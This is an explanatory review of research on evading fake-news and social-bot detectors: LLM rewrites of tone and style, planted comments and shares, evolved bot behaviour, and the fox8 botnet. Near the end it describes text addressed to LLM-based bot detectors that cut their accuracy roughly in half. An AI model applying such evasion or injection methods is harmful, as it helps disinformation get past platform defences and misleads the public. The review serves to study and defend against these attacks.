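Wu and colleagues built a detector called SheepDog to resist restyling. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone and one in a sensational or emotional tone. SheepDog then learns to give all three versions the same label. The part of its training objective that does this is

$$L_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(\tilde{y}_R, \tilde{y}) + D(\tilde{y}_F, \tilde{y})\right]$$

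$\tilde{y}$ is the prediction for the original article, and $\tilde{y}_R$ and $\tilde{y}_F$ are the predictions for the sober and sensational versions. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two predictions are and equals zero when they match. Training adds this penalty to the usual one for wrong labels. A third penalty trains SheepDog to predict the reasons an article is fake, such as a lack of credible sources. GPT-3.5 supplied the reasons used in training.

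Under the CNN and National Enquirer attack, SheepDog scored 81.0 on PolitiFact, 74.5 on GossipCop and 85.6 on LUN. Ordinary RoBERTa, the model SheepDog is built on, scored 76.2, 71.0 and 52.5. SheepDog also did at least as well as the other detectors on unaltered articles. On LUN, nearly all of the benefit came from the rewritten training articles. Without them, the score fell to 53.3, while removing the reasons lowered it only to 84.8.

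SheepDog did well against one kind of rewriting, but the test favored it because GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the attacks. A different model might change the style in ways that were not in SheepDog's training data. Wu and colleagues also relied on GPT-3.5 to check that its own training rewrites had kept the central claims.

### Changing the tone

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, January 2026) tested tone separately from any publisher's style. The researchers expected detectors to associate real news with a positive tone and fake news with a negative one, so they instructed a language model to make real articles more negative and fake ones more positive without changing any facts.

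| Detector | PolitiFact F1 | GossipCop F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.33 → 59.82 | 74.05 → 57.96 |
| SheepDog | 89.92 → 78.44 | 77.08 → 70.64 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.66 → 67.74 | 54.38 → 50.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.40 → 53.25 | 46.82 → 41.35 |

SheepDog lost about half as much as RoBERTa on PolitiFact, so its training against changes of style only partly protected it against changes of tone. The two general-purpose models at the bottom of the table, which had no training for the task, lost less but were less accurate to begin with.

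The researchers then gave LLaMA every article in three tones. LLaMA had correctly identified 22 of the 45 fakes in the PolitiFact test set. Of those 22, it labelled 10 as real when the wording was neutral, 4 when it was positive and 2 when it was negative. The researchers' original guess was wrong, as emotion of either kind seemed to make LLaMA more likely to label an article fake.

The count of ten doesn't include the fakes that LLaMA missed at first but caught after they were rewritten. The totals below account for changes in both directions.

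| Tone | PolitiFact fakes caught (of 45) | PolitiFact real flagged (of 45) | GossipCop fakes caught (of 792) | GossipCop real flagged (of 792) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 0 | 267 | 159 |
| Neutral | 16 | 5 | 201 | 162 |
| Positive | 25 | 12 | 438 | 401 |
| Negative | 30 | 13 | 505 | 431 |

Rewriting the PolitiFact fakes in neutral wording reduced the number LLaMA caught from 22 to 16. Positive and negative wording both increased it, so making a fake more emotional would have made it easier for LLaMA to catch. The larger GossipCop set shows the same pattern. But among the emotional articles in that set, LLaMA flagged real stories nearly as often as fakes, so most of its apparent skill with them came from flagging articles indiscriminately.

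Singh and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that sober rewrites did little harm and that sensational or emotional ones did most of the damage. This is partly because they measured accuracy and confidence on real and fake articles together. If neutral wording helps some fakes pass but also clears some real articles that a model had wrongly flagged, overall accuracy hardly changes. Their figures can't show whether this happened. Both studies found that emotional wording makes untrained language models more likely to call an article fake, which is most harmful to real news.

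Neutral wording helps fakes evade only some detectors. In the January study, SheepDog caught 96% of the fakes among GossipCop articles rewritten in neutral wording, but it also flagged 93% of the real ones. DeBERTa, trained on the original articles, caught 87% of the fakes and flagged 45% of the real ones. Both detectors wrongly flagged many real articles, which is the opposite of LLaMA's problem, so an attacker who didn't know which detector a platform used couldn't be sure that a neutral rewrite would help.

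### Making every article neutral

AdSent, the remedy in the January study, uses a language model to rewrite every training article in neutral wording, and LLaMA learns to classify the rewritten versions. AdSent rewrites each new article the same way before labelling it, so an attacker's choice of tone should make little difference to the label.

On neutral PolitiFact articles, AdSent scored 87.76, compared with 82.98 for SheepDog and 59.33 for LLaMA without training. On the original articles, AdSent scored 89.90, almost the same as SheepDog. It also beat SheepDog by about four to five points on all four sets that imitate publishers, even though SheepDog was trained against that attack.

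Removing tone may not have caused the improvement. AdSent uses a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, whereas SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa. The study doesn't include the obvious comparison, the same LLaMA model trained on the original articles. AdSent also has to rewrite every article before checking it, which could change facts and would be expensive on a platform with millions of posts a day.

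The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so one article changes accuracy by more than one point. The researchers ran the tests on rewritten articles once instead of averaging several runs. Training alone can also shift results by several points, since Wu and colleagues got 87.40 from RoBERTa on the same 90 original articles where the January study got 81.33. RoBERTa's 21.5-point drop after the change of tone is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but a lead of four or five points over another detector is less certain. The studies by Wu, Singh and Tahmasebi and their colleagues all use these 90 articles, so their PolitiFact results don't independently confirm one another.

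The check on facts was small too. One expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only seven of the negative ones did, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. Ten accurate neutral versions out of ten would not be unusual even if one neutral rewrite in five contained an error. The altered quotations are a bigger problem for the first experiment, which made real articles negative, because a detector that flags a real article with an altered quotation may be partly right.

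A later paper, *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026), has the same weakness. It used GPT-4o to rewrite articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness, and assumed that each rewrite kept the original's label. It checked some of the rewrites and found that the main factual claims had generally survived.

### Are people better at this than models?

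Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared people's and Llama 3.3's attempts to fool a classifier that labels short personal stories as truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. Each attacker received one story that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently, and tried to reverse the label without changing the story's meaning. Attackers had up to ten attempts and received the classifier's label and confidence after each one.

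| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth read as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People were equally good at making false stories look true and true stories look false. The model was excellent at the first task but almost useless at the second. An analysis of the wording suggests why. People added words about thinking when they wanted a story to look deceptive and removed them when they wanted it to look truthful, in line with psychological theories of lying. The model removed such words whatever its goal, and its versions always moved towards the features that those theories associate with truth.

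The researchers then asked Llama only to paraphrase the stories, with no mention of deception. On the first attempt, this made 35.4% of the lies pass as truthful, compared with 53.8% when Llama was told to fool the classifier. It made only 0.8% of the truths look like lies. Any rewording might weaken some confident labels, but that alone should have affected truths and lies about equally. Llama's usual style seems to resemble the writing this classifier had learned to associate with true stories. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a lie could therefore accidentally make it more likely to pass the classifier.

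The model also seems to have kept the gist of the stories better than people did. Independent raters judged whether each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original, and Pfründer and colleagues discarded the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings but none of the model's. But a summary leaves out most details, so a rewrite could change a date or a name and still pass.

These results may not carry over to news. The classifier judged personal stories by how they sounded, and nobody could check them against outside evidence. The study also used only one classifier, and a platform wouldn't normally show an attacker the classifier's confidence after each try. Still, the results suggest that a propagandist has little reason to rewrite stories by hand when a model is better at making lies sound true.

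### Is a machine-written fake easier or harder to catch?

Two studies from September 2023 reached seemingly contradictory results, but both are valid because the studies used different kinds of detector. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found that detectors tend to call machine-written text fake, even when it is true. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, found that false stories are often harder to detect after a model rewrites them.

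Su and colleagues trained detectors on real news written by people, fake news written by people and fake news written by ChatGPT, so every machine-written article in the training data was fake. On GossipCop stories, the larger version of RoBERTa detected 99.9% of the machine-written fakes but only 78.0% of the human-written ones. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase real stories, the same detector classified only 24.2% of them as real, because it had learned to treat ChatGPT's writing as a sign of falsehood.

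After the researchers added paraphrased real news to the training data, RoBERTa classified 90.7% of such stories as real. It also detected 84.5% of the human-written fakes, up from 78.0%. Changing the mix of training examples largely removed the bias that the original mix had caused.

Chen and Shu used language models as detectors without training them on labelled news, so the detectors could not have learned to treat machine-written text as fake. All the test items were false. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4 caught, along with results for ten people who read items based on the PolitiFact stories.

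| Reader and source | Original | Paraphrased | Rewritten to sound serious | New article from the opening sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PolitiFact | 48.6% | 41.7% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4, GossipCop | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4, CoAID (COVID-19) | 52.7% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| People, PolitiFact | 40.7% | 38.4% | 24.2% | 21.4% |

Paraphrasing alone made little difference to the share of fake stories people caught, but rewriting them in a serious tone cut that share by two fifths. This is worse for the public than fooling a detector alone, since the same rewrite can get a story past a filter and make it more believable to readers. GPT-4 also did worse on the rewritten PolitiFact and CoAID items. It caught so few of the original GossipCop fakes that its results there are almost useless for judging the effect of rewriting. In the same test, two smaller models, Llama2-7B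 and Llama2-13B, were more sensitive to plain paraphrasing, and each caught over 12 percentage points fewer of the PolitiFact fakes after it.

The last column overstates the effect of style. For those items, ChatGPT wrote a new article from a few sentences, so it may have left out details that would have exposed the original as false. The test also contained no true stories, so its results can't distinguish a detector that had started labeling fewer stories of any kind as fake from one that could no longer tell true stories from false ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old.

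In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) trained RoBERTa on different mixtures of data and measured how many machine-written fakes it caught. Changing the mixture could raise or lower that number substantially.

| Real news in training | Fake news in training | Machine-written fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All paraphrased by a machine | All human-written | 4.41% |
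| All paraphrased by a machine | One third machine-written | 98.04% |
| Half human, half machine | All human-written | 20.44% |
| All human-written | One third machine-written | About 99% |

In the first row, every machine-written training article was real, so the detector accepted nearly every machine-written fake. Adding some machine-written fakes to the training data reversed this. The detector in the last row looks as good as the one in the second, but it also flagged many real articles that a machine had paraphrased. Su, Zhuo and their co-authors had reported the same bias.

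A detector trained only on human-written news separated real from fake machine-written articles almost as well as it did human-written ones. Chen and Shu had doubted that conventional trained detectors would be practical against machine-written misinformation, partly because it would be hard for people to label enough examples. Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that such examples may not be necessary. They recommend training on human-written articles alone when nobody knows how much of the incoming news is machine-written.

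That advice has limits, because the fakes in their test were articles that ChatGPT had made up from existing headlines without being told to imitate a respected newspaper or remove emotional language. RoBERTa trained on ordinary news did badly in the tests by Wu and colleagues, where the stories were rewritten to change those cues. A detector that is fair to machine-written text in general can still be vulnerable to a model given specific instructions about style.

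### Machine-written doesn't mean false

A machine-text detector estimates whether software wrote a text, while a fake-news detector estimates whether the text is false. A journalist may use a chatbot to polish an accurate report, and a person may type a lie by hand. A platform that treated machine writing as proof of falsehood would flag the accurate report and miss the lie, and it would wrongly flag more reports as more newsrooms used chatbots.

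Hiding that software wrote a text takes different methods from hiding that the text is false. To hide that software wrote it, an attacker makes the word choices look more human, whether or not the text is true. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) used one machine-text detector to guide a paraphrasing model, which cut detection rates by an average of 88% across eight detectors. To hide that a story is false, an attacker removes whatever the fake-news detector associates with falsehood, which might be an angry tone, a tabloid style or a claim that conflicts with the evidence the detector retrieves.

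Disguising machine writing and evading a fake-news detector overlap only when the detector has learned to count machine writing against a story. The RoBERTa detector that rejected three quarters of ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news had learned to do this, so an attacker might have fooled it by making a fake sound more human. The same disguise would probably help much less against a detector trained only on human-written articles, because it had no machine-written examples to learn from.

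## How can fake comments and shares mislead a detector?

Some fake-news detectors judge a story partly by its comments and by the accounts that share it, since those accounts may have shared fake stories before. Anyone with an account can comment or share, so an attacker can change the detector's verdict without editing the article. The attacker can also make someone else's true report look fake. Bots suit this attack because they already comment and share in large numbers.

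In tests, planted comments fooled detectors most of the time when a story had no other comments. Planted shares worked well against one common type of detector and much less well against two others. Both attacks take more effort once a story has many genuine reactions. Platforms don't say whether they use comments and shares to detect fake news.

### MALCOM

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, described the first attack of this kind. MALCOM is a program that writes comments to make a detector give whichever label the attacker wants. The attacker trains it in five steps:

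1. The program learns to write comments by predicting each next word in real ones, given the article.
2. The attacker trains a stand-in detector on labelled articles and their comments.
3. A second network learns to tell the program's comments from real ones, and the program adjusts its writing to fool that network.
4. The program adjusts its comments to match the topics of the headlines.
5. The stand-in detector reads each article with the new comment added, and the program adjusts to push the result towards the chosen label.

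The last three steps repeat until the program stops improving. The fifth reduces a penalty that can be written as

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log f_y(x, C \cup \{c\})$$

Here $x$ is the article, $C$ is its existing comments, and $c$ is the new comment. $f_y$ is the probability that the stand-in detector gives to the chosen label $y$. For each new article, the program writes several comments and keeps the one that best fits the topic, without having to query the real detector.

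In one example, a detector correctly classified an article from *The Guardian* as real, but classified it as fake after the program added the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago". The comment doesn't dispute anything in the article, so the detector was reacting to the kind of words that appeared under fake stories in its training data.

Le and colleagues tested the attack on GossipCop and on PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours about nine breaking news events. They report that it misled five detectors 94% of the time when the goal was a "real" label and 93.5% of the time when the goal was a "fake" label. Against black-box detectors, it produced a "real" label 90% of the time. The 93.5% figure appears to be the average of two white-box tests, which gave 92% and 95%, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would make a black-box detector label true stories "fake".

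These rates probably overstate how often the comments caused a detector to label a fake story "real". The team counted how often a detector gave the attacker's chosen label to articles it would otherwise classify correctly. That seems to include true stories, which the detector would already label "real". The results also include an unexplained baseline, which averages 54% against the black-box detectors. If this is the share of articles labelled "real" without an attack, MALCOM changed the label on about three quarters of the rest.

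### Are generated comments realistic enough?

A comment that looks fake may be removed before a detector reads it. Le and colleagues asked online workers whether comments came from a person or a machine. The workers recognised 61% of the machine-written ones, which was not reliably better than guessing, although there were only 46 answers. A simple classifier that counted types of words was 68% accurate.

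*Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Koren, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) reports that software can identify synthetic comments with 99% accuracy. A good classifier can find patterns that people and word counts miss. This matters to an attacker because a platform that achieved the same accuracy could delete nearly all the planted comments.

Reusing comments that people have written avoids this problem. Koren and colleagues measured how much adding a single real comment to an article with no others changed a detector's confidence that the article was fake. To make a fake article look real, they added a comment that had lowered this confidence for a true article. This worked at least as well as MALCOM in nearly all their tests. It also worked when they chose the comments using a stand-in for the target detector.

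MALCOM's results had already suggested that attackers might not need a generator. Copying a real comment from a similar article with the desired label succeeded about 74% of the time against the black-box detectors, compared with 89% for MALCOM. A filter for machine-written text wouldn't catch copied comments, though a search for duplicates might.

Language models now write far better comments than a 2020 network did. In *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested 13 ways of tampering with comments, most of them using the language model Mistral-7B. They tested seven detectors on ten datasets covering hate speech, sarcasm, rumours and fake news. The worst result was for dEFEND, a detector that compares an article with its comments. When the model wrote comments in the role of the story's publisher, dEFEND's F1 fell by 14.4%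 and its accuracy by 11.4%.

Repeating one existing comment five times, which a basic bot can do, reduced dEFEND's accuracy by 10.1%, almost as much as the language model did. The same attack reduced the accuracy of another detector, GET, by only 2.5%, so the damage depends heavily on how a detector combines comments.

Researchers are still looking for fake comments that mislead detectors more effectively. In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) guide the writing of these comments with methods that explain a detector's decisions.

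### Changing who appears to share a story

Other detectors use a graph that links each account to the stories it has shared. The detector, called a graph neural network, describes each story partly by its sharers, and each sharer partly by the other stories that person shared. At each layer $l$ of the network, the description $h_v$ of a story $v$ becomes

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\left(h_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \text{AGG}\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \text{ shared } v\}\right)$$

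AGG combines the descriptions $h_u$ of the accounts that shared the story, for example by averaging them. The operator $\oplus$ joins the result to the story's previous description, and the network applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to the joined description.

A toy detector could give each account a suspicion score equal to the proportion of fakes among the stories it has shared, and give each story the average score of its sharers. An account that has shared only two fakes scores 1. If the attacker then uses it to share three true stories, its score falls to 0.4. This lowers the scores of both fakes, even though the attacker hasn't changed their text or added any shares to them.

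Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, had software learn which stories each account should share. They simulated three groups of attackers, using real accounts from the data:

| Group | Accounts chosen | Cost | Influence | PolitiFact budget | GossipCop budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | One earlier share | Low | Low | 100 accounts, 1 new share each | 1,000 accounts, 1 each |
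| Cyborgs (part human, part automated) | More than 10 earlier shares | Moderate | Moderate | 50 accounts, 3 each | 500 accounts, 3 each |
| Paid crowd workers | More than 20 earlier shares, all of true stories | High | High | 20 accounts, 5 each | 100 accounts, 5 each |

The PolitiFact graph had 276,277 users and about 1.07 million shares, and the GossipCop graph had 565,660 users and 3.08 million shares. The attackers could add up to 350 shares to the PolitiFact graph and 3,000 to the GossipCop graph, or about 0.03% and 0.1% of the existing totals.

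A separate program, or agent, controlled each group and was trained by reinforcement learning. All the agents received a reward of 1 if the detector misclassified the target story and −1 otherwise. They had access to the whole graph and the detector's design but not its weights, so they trained on a substitute detector with the same design.

The table shows the percentage of fake stories that each detector misclassified after the accounts shared other stories. In the random version, the attackers chose their shares without learning.

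| Detector | PolitiFact, random | PolitiFact, learned | GossipCop, random | GossipCop, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45% | 92% | 28% | 64% |
| GAT | 14% | 33% | 6% | 21% |
| GraphSAGE | 13% | 28% | 25% | 36% |

GCN was the easiest to fool. It combines neighbours using a weighted average, which a few unusual connections can shift, while GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The attack also made true stories look fake, with success rates of 31% and 89% against GCN on the two datasets and 18–28% against the other detectors.

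The attack on GCN was clearly effective, but the lower figures for the other detectors may include many stories that they would have misclassified anyway. Wang and colleagues divided the number of misclassified targets by the total number of targets, and GraphSAGE was only 80% accurate on PolitiFact before the attack. If the targets were typical, its 28% failure rate after the attack was about eight points above its usual error rate.

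Popular stories were much harder to attack. Crowd-worker accounts succeeded against 14–30% of fake stories with fewer than ten shares, but only 2–6% of those with 100 or more. Crowd workers also did better than the same number of bots or cyborgs, because their history of sharing true news had more influence. An operator with many bots might therefore get more from a few accounts with long, respectable records, which take time or money to acquire.

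### Training a detector with planted comments

Developers can add malicious comments to a detector's training data so that it learns to give them less weight. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to write comments that distorted facts, confused the logic or manipulated emotions. Before this training, emotional comments misled detectors most often, with an average success rate of 28.3%, compared with 24.1% for confused logic and 20.6% for distorted facts.

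CogniDir checks the detector after each round of training and adds more of whichever type is causing the most trouble. For each type $j$, it calculates a vulnerability score $s_j$ and then the type's share $p_j$ of the comments in the next round:

$$s_j = -a_j \log q_j - (1-a_j)\log(1-q_j), \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j + 1}{\sum_k (s_k + 1)}$$

$a_j$ is the detector's accuracy on articles with comments of that type, and $q_j$ is the typical probability it gives to the correct label. The table shows macro-F1 on Weibo16, a set of Chinese social media posts.

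| Detector | Original comments | Under attack | Under attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.716 |

CogniDir recovered almost completely. GenFEND, another detector that reads comments, regained most of its loss, while dEFEND barely improved. Under attack, Qwen, a general-purpose language model, scored below the roughly 0.38 that a program would get by labelling every post real. The comments must have pushed it towards wrong answers rather than just confusing it.

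It is less clear that the results come from CogniDir's way of choosing comments. At the start of training, its accuracy was 82% on posts with distorted facts, 69% with confused logic and 59% with emotional manipulation. If its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, the formula would give the three types shares of about 31%, 34% and 35%, nearly an equal split. Yet replacing the vulnerability scores with random ones reduced F1 under attack from 0.945 to 0.821, a larger drop than such a small departure from an equal split should explain.

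The test sets were small, with 182 posts from Weibo16 and 55 from the English dataset, RumourEval-19. The same three language models generated both the training and attack comments. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't thoroughly tested the detector against comments from unfamiliar models or deliberately misleading comments from real users. The results show that a detector can learn to resist a kind of comment it was trained on, but an attacker could switch to another kind.

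Wan and colleagues tried three other defences: filtering out machine-written comments, splitting the comments into groups and taking a majority vote, and updating the detector whenever experts corrected a mistake. Updating worked best, but it needs a steady supply of corrected labels, and developers can't tell when they have done enough.

A platform could also ignore comments. In the same study, reading comments improved accuracy by an average of only 0.78% for BERT and 0.56% for DeBERTa, relative to the same models without comments, which is a small benefit given the risk of fake comments. Comments might help more when someone has rewritten a fake article to look respectable, because the attacker doesn't control what genuine readers say about it. The averages come from unaltered articles, so they don't measure that benefit.

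### When would this work on a real platform?

The timing of fake comments matters most. MALCOM's main tests used articles with no existing comments, which are the easiest to attack. In white-box tests on articles with up to 20 comments, the attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time if the attacker added two comments for every five already there. At that ratio, an attacker would add eight comments to a story with 20, which is easy for a group of bots but more conspicuous than adding one.

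Platforms have a reason to run detectors early, since a verdict is most useful before a story spreads. *HAT4RD* (2022) describes a rumour detector that was about 91% accurate with only five posts. One or two posts from an attacker would then make up a large share of the evidence. A platform could check the story again after more people had responded, but many readers might have seen it by then.

Fake comments must also get past moderation. Le and colleagues tested a filter that removed comments with more than one suspicious spelling or too little connection to the article. MALCOM's comments passed the spelling check more often than real ones, and the filter removed about a third of the copied human comments. A stricter filter could therefore delete many of the genuine comments that the detector needs. Platforms can also remove the accounts that post fake comments, but none of these experiments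 simulated this.

The attacker needs a detector that uses reactions to a story, and a substitute model similar enough to practise on. In MALCOM's tests, the substitute and the target were assumed to have the same training data, which would be unlikely if a platform used its own private data. The closest known example on a platform is Facebook's TIES, which uses a user's sequence of posts to find malicious accounts. According to *Advances in AI for web integrity, equity, and well-being*, adding even one post could change the classification made by models of this kind. TIES shows that a large platform has used a model that outsiders can influence by posting. Because it labels accounts rather than news stories, it does not show that planted comments would change how the platform treats a story.

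## How do automated accounts avoid being recognised as bots?

Planted comments and shares only work while the accounts behind them stay online, so operators disguise those accounts, mostly by copying whatever human traits detectors are checking at the time. Profiles, posting schedules and text are now easy to imitate, but it is harder to attract real followers or to hide that many accounts are promoting the same thing. Researchers disagree about how well detectors ever worked, because in many test datasets the bots and humans are easy to tell apart for reasons that have little to do with automation.

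### From posting rates to language models

The first social bots, around 2010, were crude. According to Cresci and colleagues, a detector could find them from fixed profile details or simple counts of activity. Ferrara describes early rules that flagged high posting rates, lopsided follower numbers, new accounts and repetitive content. An operator could get around most of these rules by posting less often and varying the text.

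From 2011, researchers looked for features that would catch more careful bots and trained models to weigh those features. Cresci and colleagues write that features which at first seemed to work soon gave poor results. The detector Botometer uses more than 1,000 features. It combines the votes of many learned rules, each of which uses a few features to judge whether an account looks more like the bots or the people in the training data. Because spammers, fake followers and political bots behave differently, a later version has a separate classifier for each type.

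The next detectors used neural networks to process the text of posts, so researchers didn't have to specify in advance which features indicate a bot. Others modelled the follower network, since a bot with a convincing profile may still be surrounded by other bots. Most recently, researchers have given an account's profile and posts to a large language model and prompted it to classify the account. This needs little or no training data, and the model can generate an explanation for its answer, but a bot's operator can write posts designed to influence the model.

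### Simulating the next generation

A detector designed in response to the latest bots always lags behind newer ones. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) tried to anticipate new bots by simulating how bots might evolve. They wrote each account's history as a string of letters, with T for a tweet, C for a reply and A for a retweet. An account that tweets twice, retweets, tweets, replies and tweets again becomes TTATCT.

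Accounts that run the same program tend to share long stretches of behaviour. If each letter stands for one action, the longest run that TTATCT and CATTAT share is TTAT, which is four actions long. For a larger group, the researchers found the longest run shared by at least two accounts, then by at least three, and so on up to the whole group. Plotting these lengths gives a curve that shows how alike the accounts are.

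Their program, GenBot, used a genetic algorithm to make the curve for a group of bots resemble the curve for a group of people. It repeatedly kept the most human-like groups, combined their sequences and made random changes. It measured the distance between the two curves as

$$D(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_{KL}(P,Q) + d_{KL}(Q,P)\right]$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the human and bot curves, rescaled as probability distributions, and $d_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which SheepDog also uses to compare predictions. The algorithm could also require the bots to keep doing a job such as mass retweeting, since a bot that behaves like a person in every respect may be no use to its operator.

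The evolved bots evaded the leading detectors of the time. One of these detectors looked for the same shared sequences that GenBot had learned to avoid, so its failure isn't surprising. In their 2021 overview, Cresci and colleagues acknowledge that early simulations like this one were tailored to particular detectors. The simulation also covered only the order of actions, while a real operator has to produce believable text and profiles too. Its main value was to defenders, who could study the artificial bots before similar ones appeared. Later researchers trained detectors on artificial bots and reported better detection.

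### What detectors made of fox8

The accounts in the fox8 botnet looked ordinary one at a time. Yang and Menczer traced the botnet's 1,140 accounts through ChatGPT refusals posted by mistake and links to three suspicious websites. Among the accounts' recent tweets, 1,205 revealed that a language model had written them. Of these, 81% were refusals to produce harmful or hateful content, and another 12% were statements that the model couldn't do something, such as open a tweet. These figures don't show that most of the botnet's posts were hateful, because harmful requests are more likely to produce a refusal.

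On average, the accounts had 74 followers, followed 140 others and had posted about 150 tweets. Most were over seven years old, so a rule that flagged new accounts would have missed them. They posted original tweets, replies and retweets, and only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites.

Botometer, which scores accounts from 0 to 5, missed nearly all the fox8 accounts, scoring them below the midpoint that Yang and Menczer used as a cut-off. The version they tested was trained on bots that predated ChatGPT.

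Tools for detecting machine-written text did little better. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's classifier recognised most of the refusals, but its scores for the other tweets covered the whole range. When Yang and Menczer averaged the classifier's scores over each account's tweets, the best cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.84 on a test set with equal numbers of fox8 and human accounts.

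That result didn't hold for ordinary accounts. When the researchers applied the same cut-off to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 (41%). They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Short posts caused many of the errors; "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60 out of 100. The researchers had also chosen the cut-off using the same accounts on which they calculated the F1 score, which made it look better than it was.

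The accounts were much easier to recognise as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet and was followed by about 13, with little variation, whereas real follower counts vary widely. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase "as an AI language model". The bots also had similar mixtures of tweets, replies and retweets, which suggests that one program chose their actions at fixed rates. But an analyst has to know which accounts to compare before these patterns are visible, and the refusals had provided that lead.

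### Which signals are expensive to fake?

Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, consider posts easy to fake, profile data harder, and network connections hardest. The fox8 accounts suggest that difficulty also varies within these categories, since they had stolen photos and old registration dates, and their connections were mostly with each other.

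| Signal | Rough cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone of posts | Very low | A language model can write or rewrite every post |
| Profile text and photo | Very low | Both can be invented or copied |
| Timing and mix of actions | Low | Software can vary them, though many accounts may end up with the same pattern |
| Account age | Moderate | The operator has to wait or obtain old accounts |
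| Number of followers | Moderate | Online markets sell fake followers |
| Attention from real people | High | Strangers have to choose to follow or reply |
| Appearing unconnected to the operator's other accounts | High | The accounts exist to promote the same things |

An operator could hide the connection in the last row by having each account promote something different, but then the accounts would no longer amplify one message. This makes coordination the most useful signal for defenders, though it isn't proof, because genuine supporters of a cause also follow one another and share the same links.

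Network data can also be misleading. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* that network-based detectors scored lower when simulated bot networks had more realistic ties.

### Language models as judges

Orenstein and Birman tested language models as bot detectors in a study from August 2026. They gave three small open models the profile data and tweets of 1,000 bot accounts and 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20. Without an attack, Llama-3-8B classified 90.8% of accounts correctly and Gemma-7B 89.3%. Mistral-7B scored 52%, little better than chance, because it labelled almost every account human.

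The researchers tried two families of black-box attack. One rewrites a bot's posts to sound more like a genuine user's. The other adds text addressed to the model, exploiting a weakness shared by language models used for sentiment analysis. The table shows average accuracy for each family.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Rewritten posts | 84.6% | 60.5% |
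| Text addressed to the model | 48.8% | 46.6% |

The study reports a reduction in accuracy of up to 48%. This is the relative change in Gemma's accuracy, which fell from 89.3% to 46.6%, or about 43 percentage points. The drop understates how badly Gemma did at catching bots. Half the accounts belonged to people, and Gemma had correctly labelled 92% of them, enough for 46% accuracy even if it caught no bots. If its labels for people didn't change, Gemma caught only about one bot in 80 during the second kind of attack. Llama caught about 15%.

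Rewriting posts did less damage than text addressed to the classifier, but it is probably the more practical attack. A rewritten post can look normal, while text addressed to a classifier looks strange to human readers and gives a platform something specific to search for. Rewriting also takes little skill, since a plain request for a more legitimate-sounding version hurt Llama's detection more, on average, than the more elaborate rewriting methods. Mistral, the worst detector of the three models, produced the most effective rewrites.

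Some of the smaller differences may not mean much. When the researchers repeated the test without attacks about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen to 84.9%. Gemma's had fallen ten points to 79.5%, a drop about a third as large as the one caused by rewriting. The researchers suggest that updates to the models may be responsible, although a model stored on a local computer changes only if somebody replaces it.

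Orenstein and Birman then built a defence called LSABRE, which combines several models and instructions. A group of checks votes on whether an account's text shows signs of tampering. If they flag it, the system adds warnings and other protective instructions before the detector classifies the account. Other accounts go straight to the detector.

| Condition | Accuracy | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged |
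|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| Attack, no defence | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| Attack, with LSABRE | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

The first two rows are averages for Llama and Gemma. LSABRE recovered most of the lost accuracy, and its false-positive rate was almost the same as the detectors' rate without an attack. But that rate was already about 13%, which would mean flagging many genuine users as bots on a large platform.

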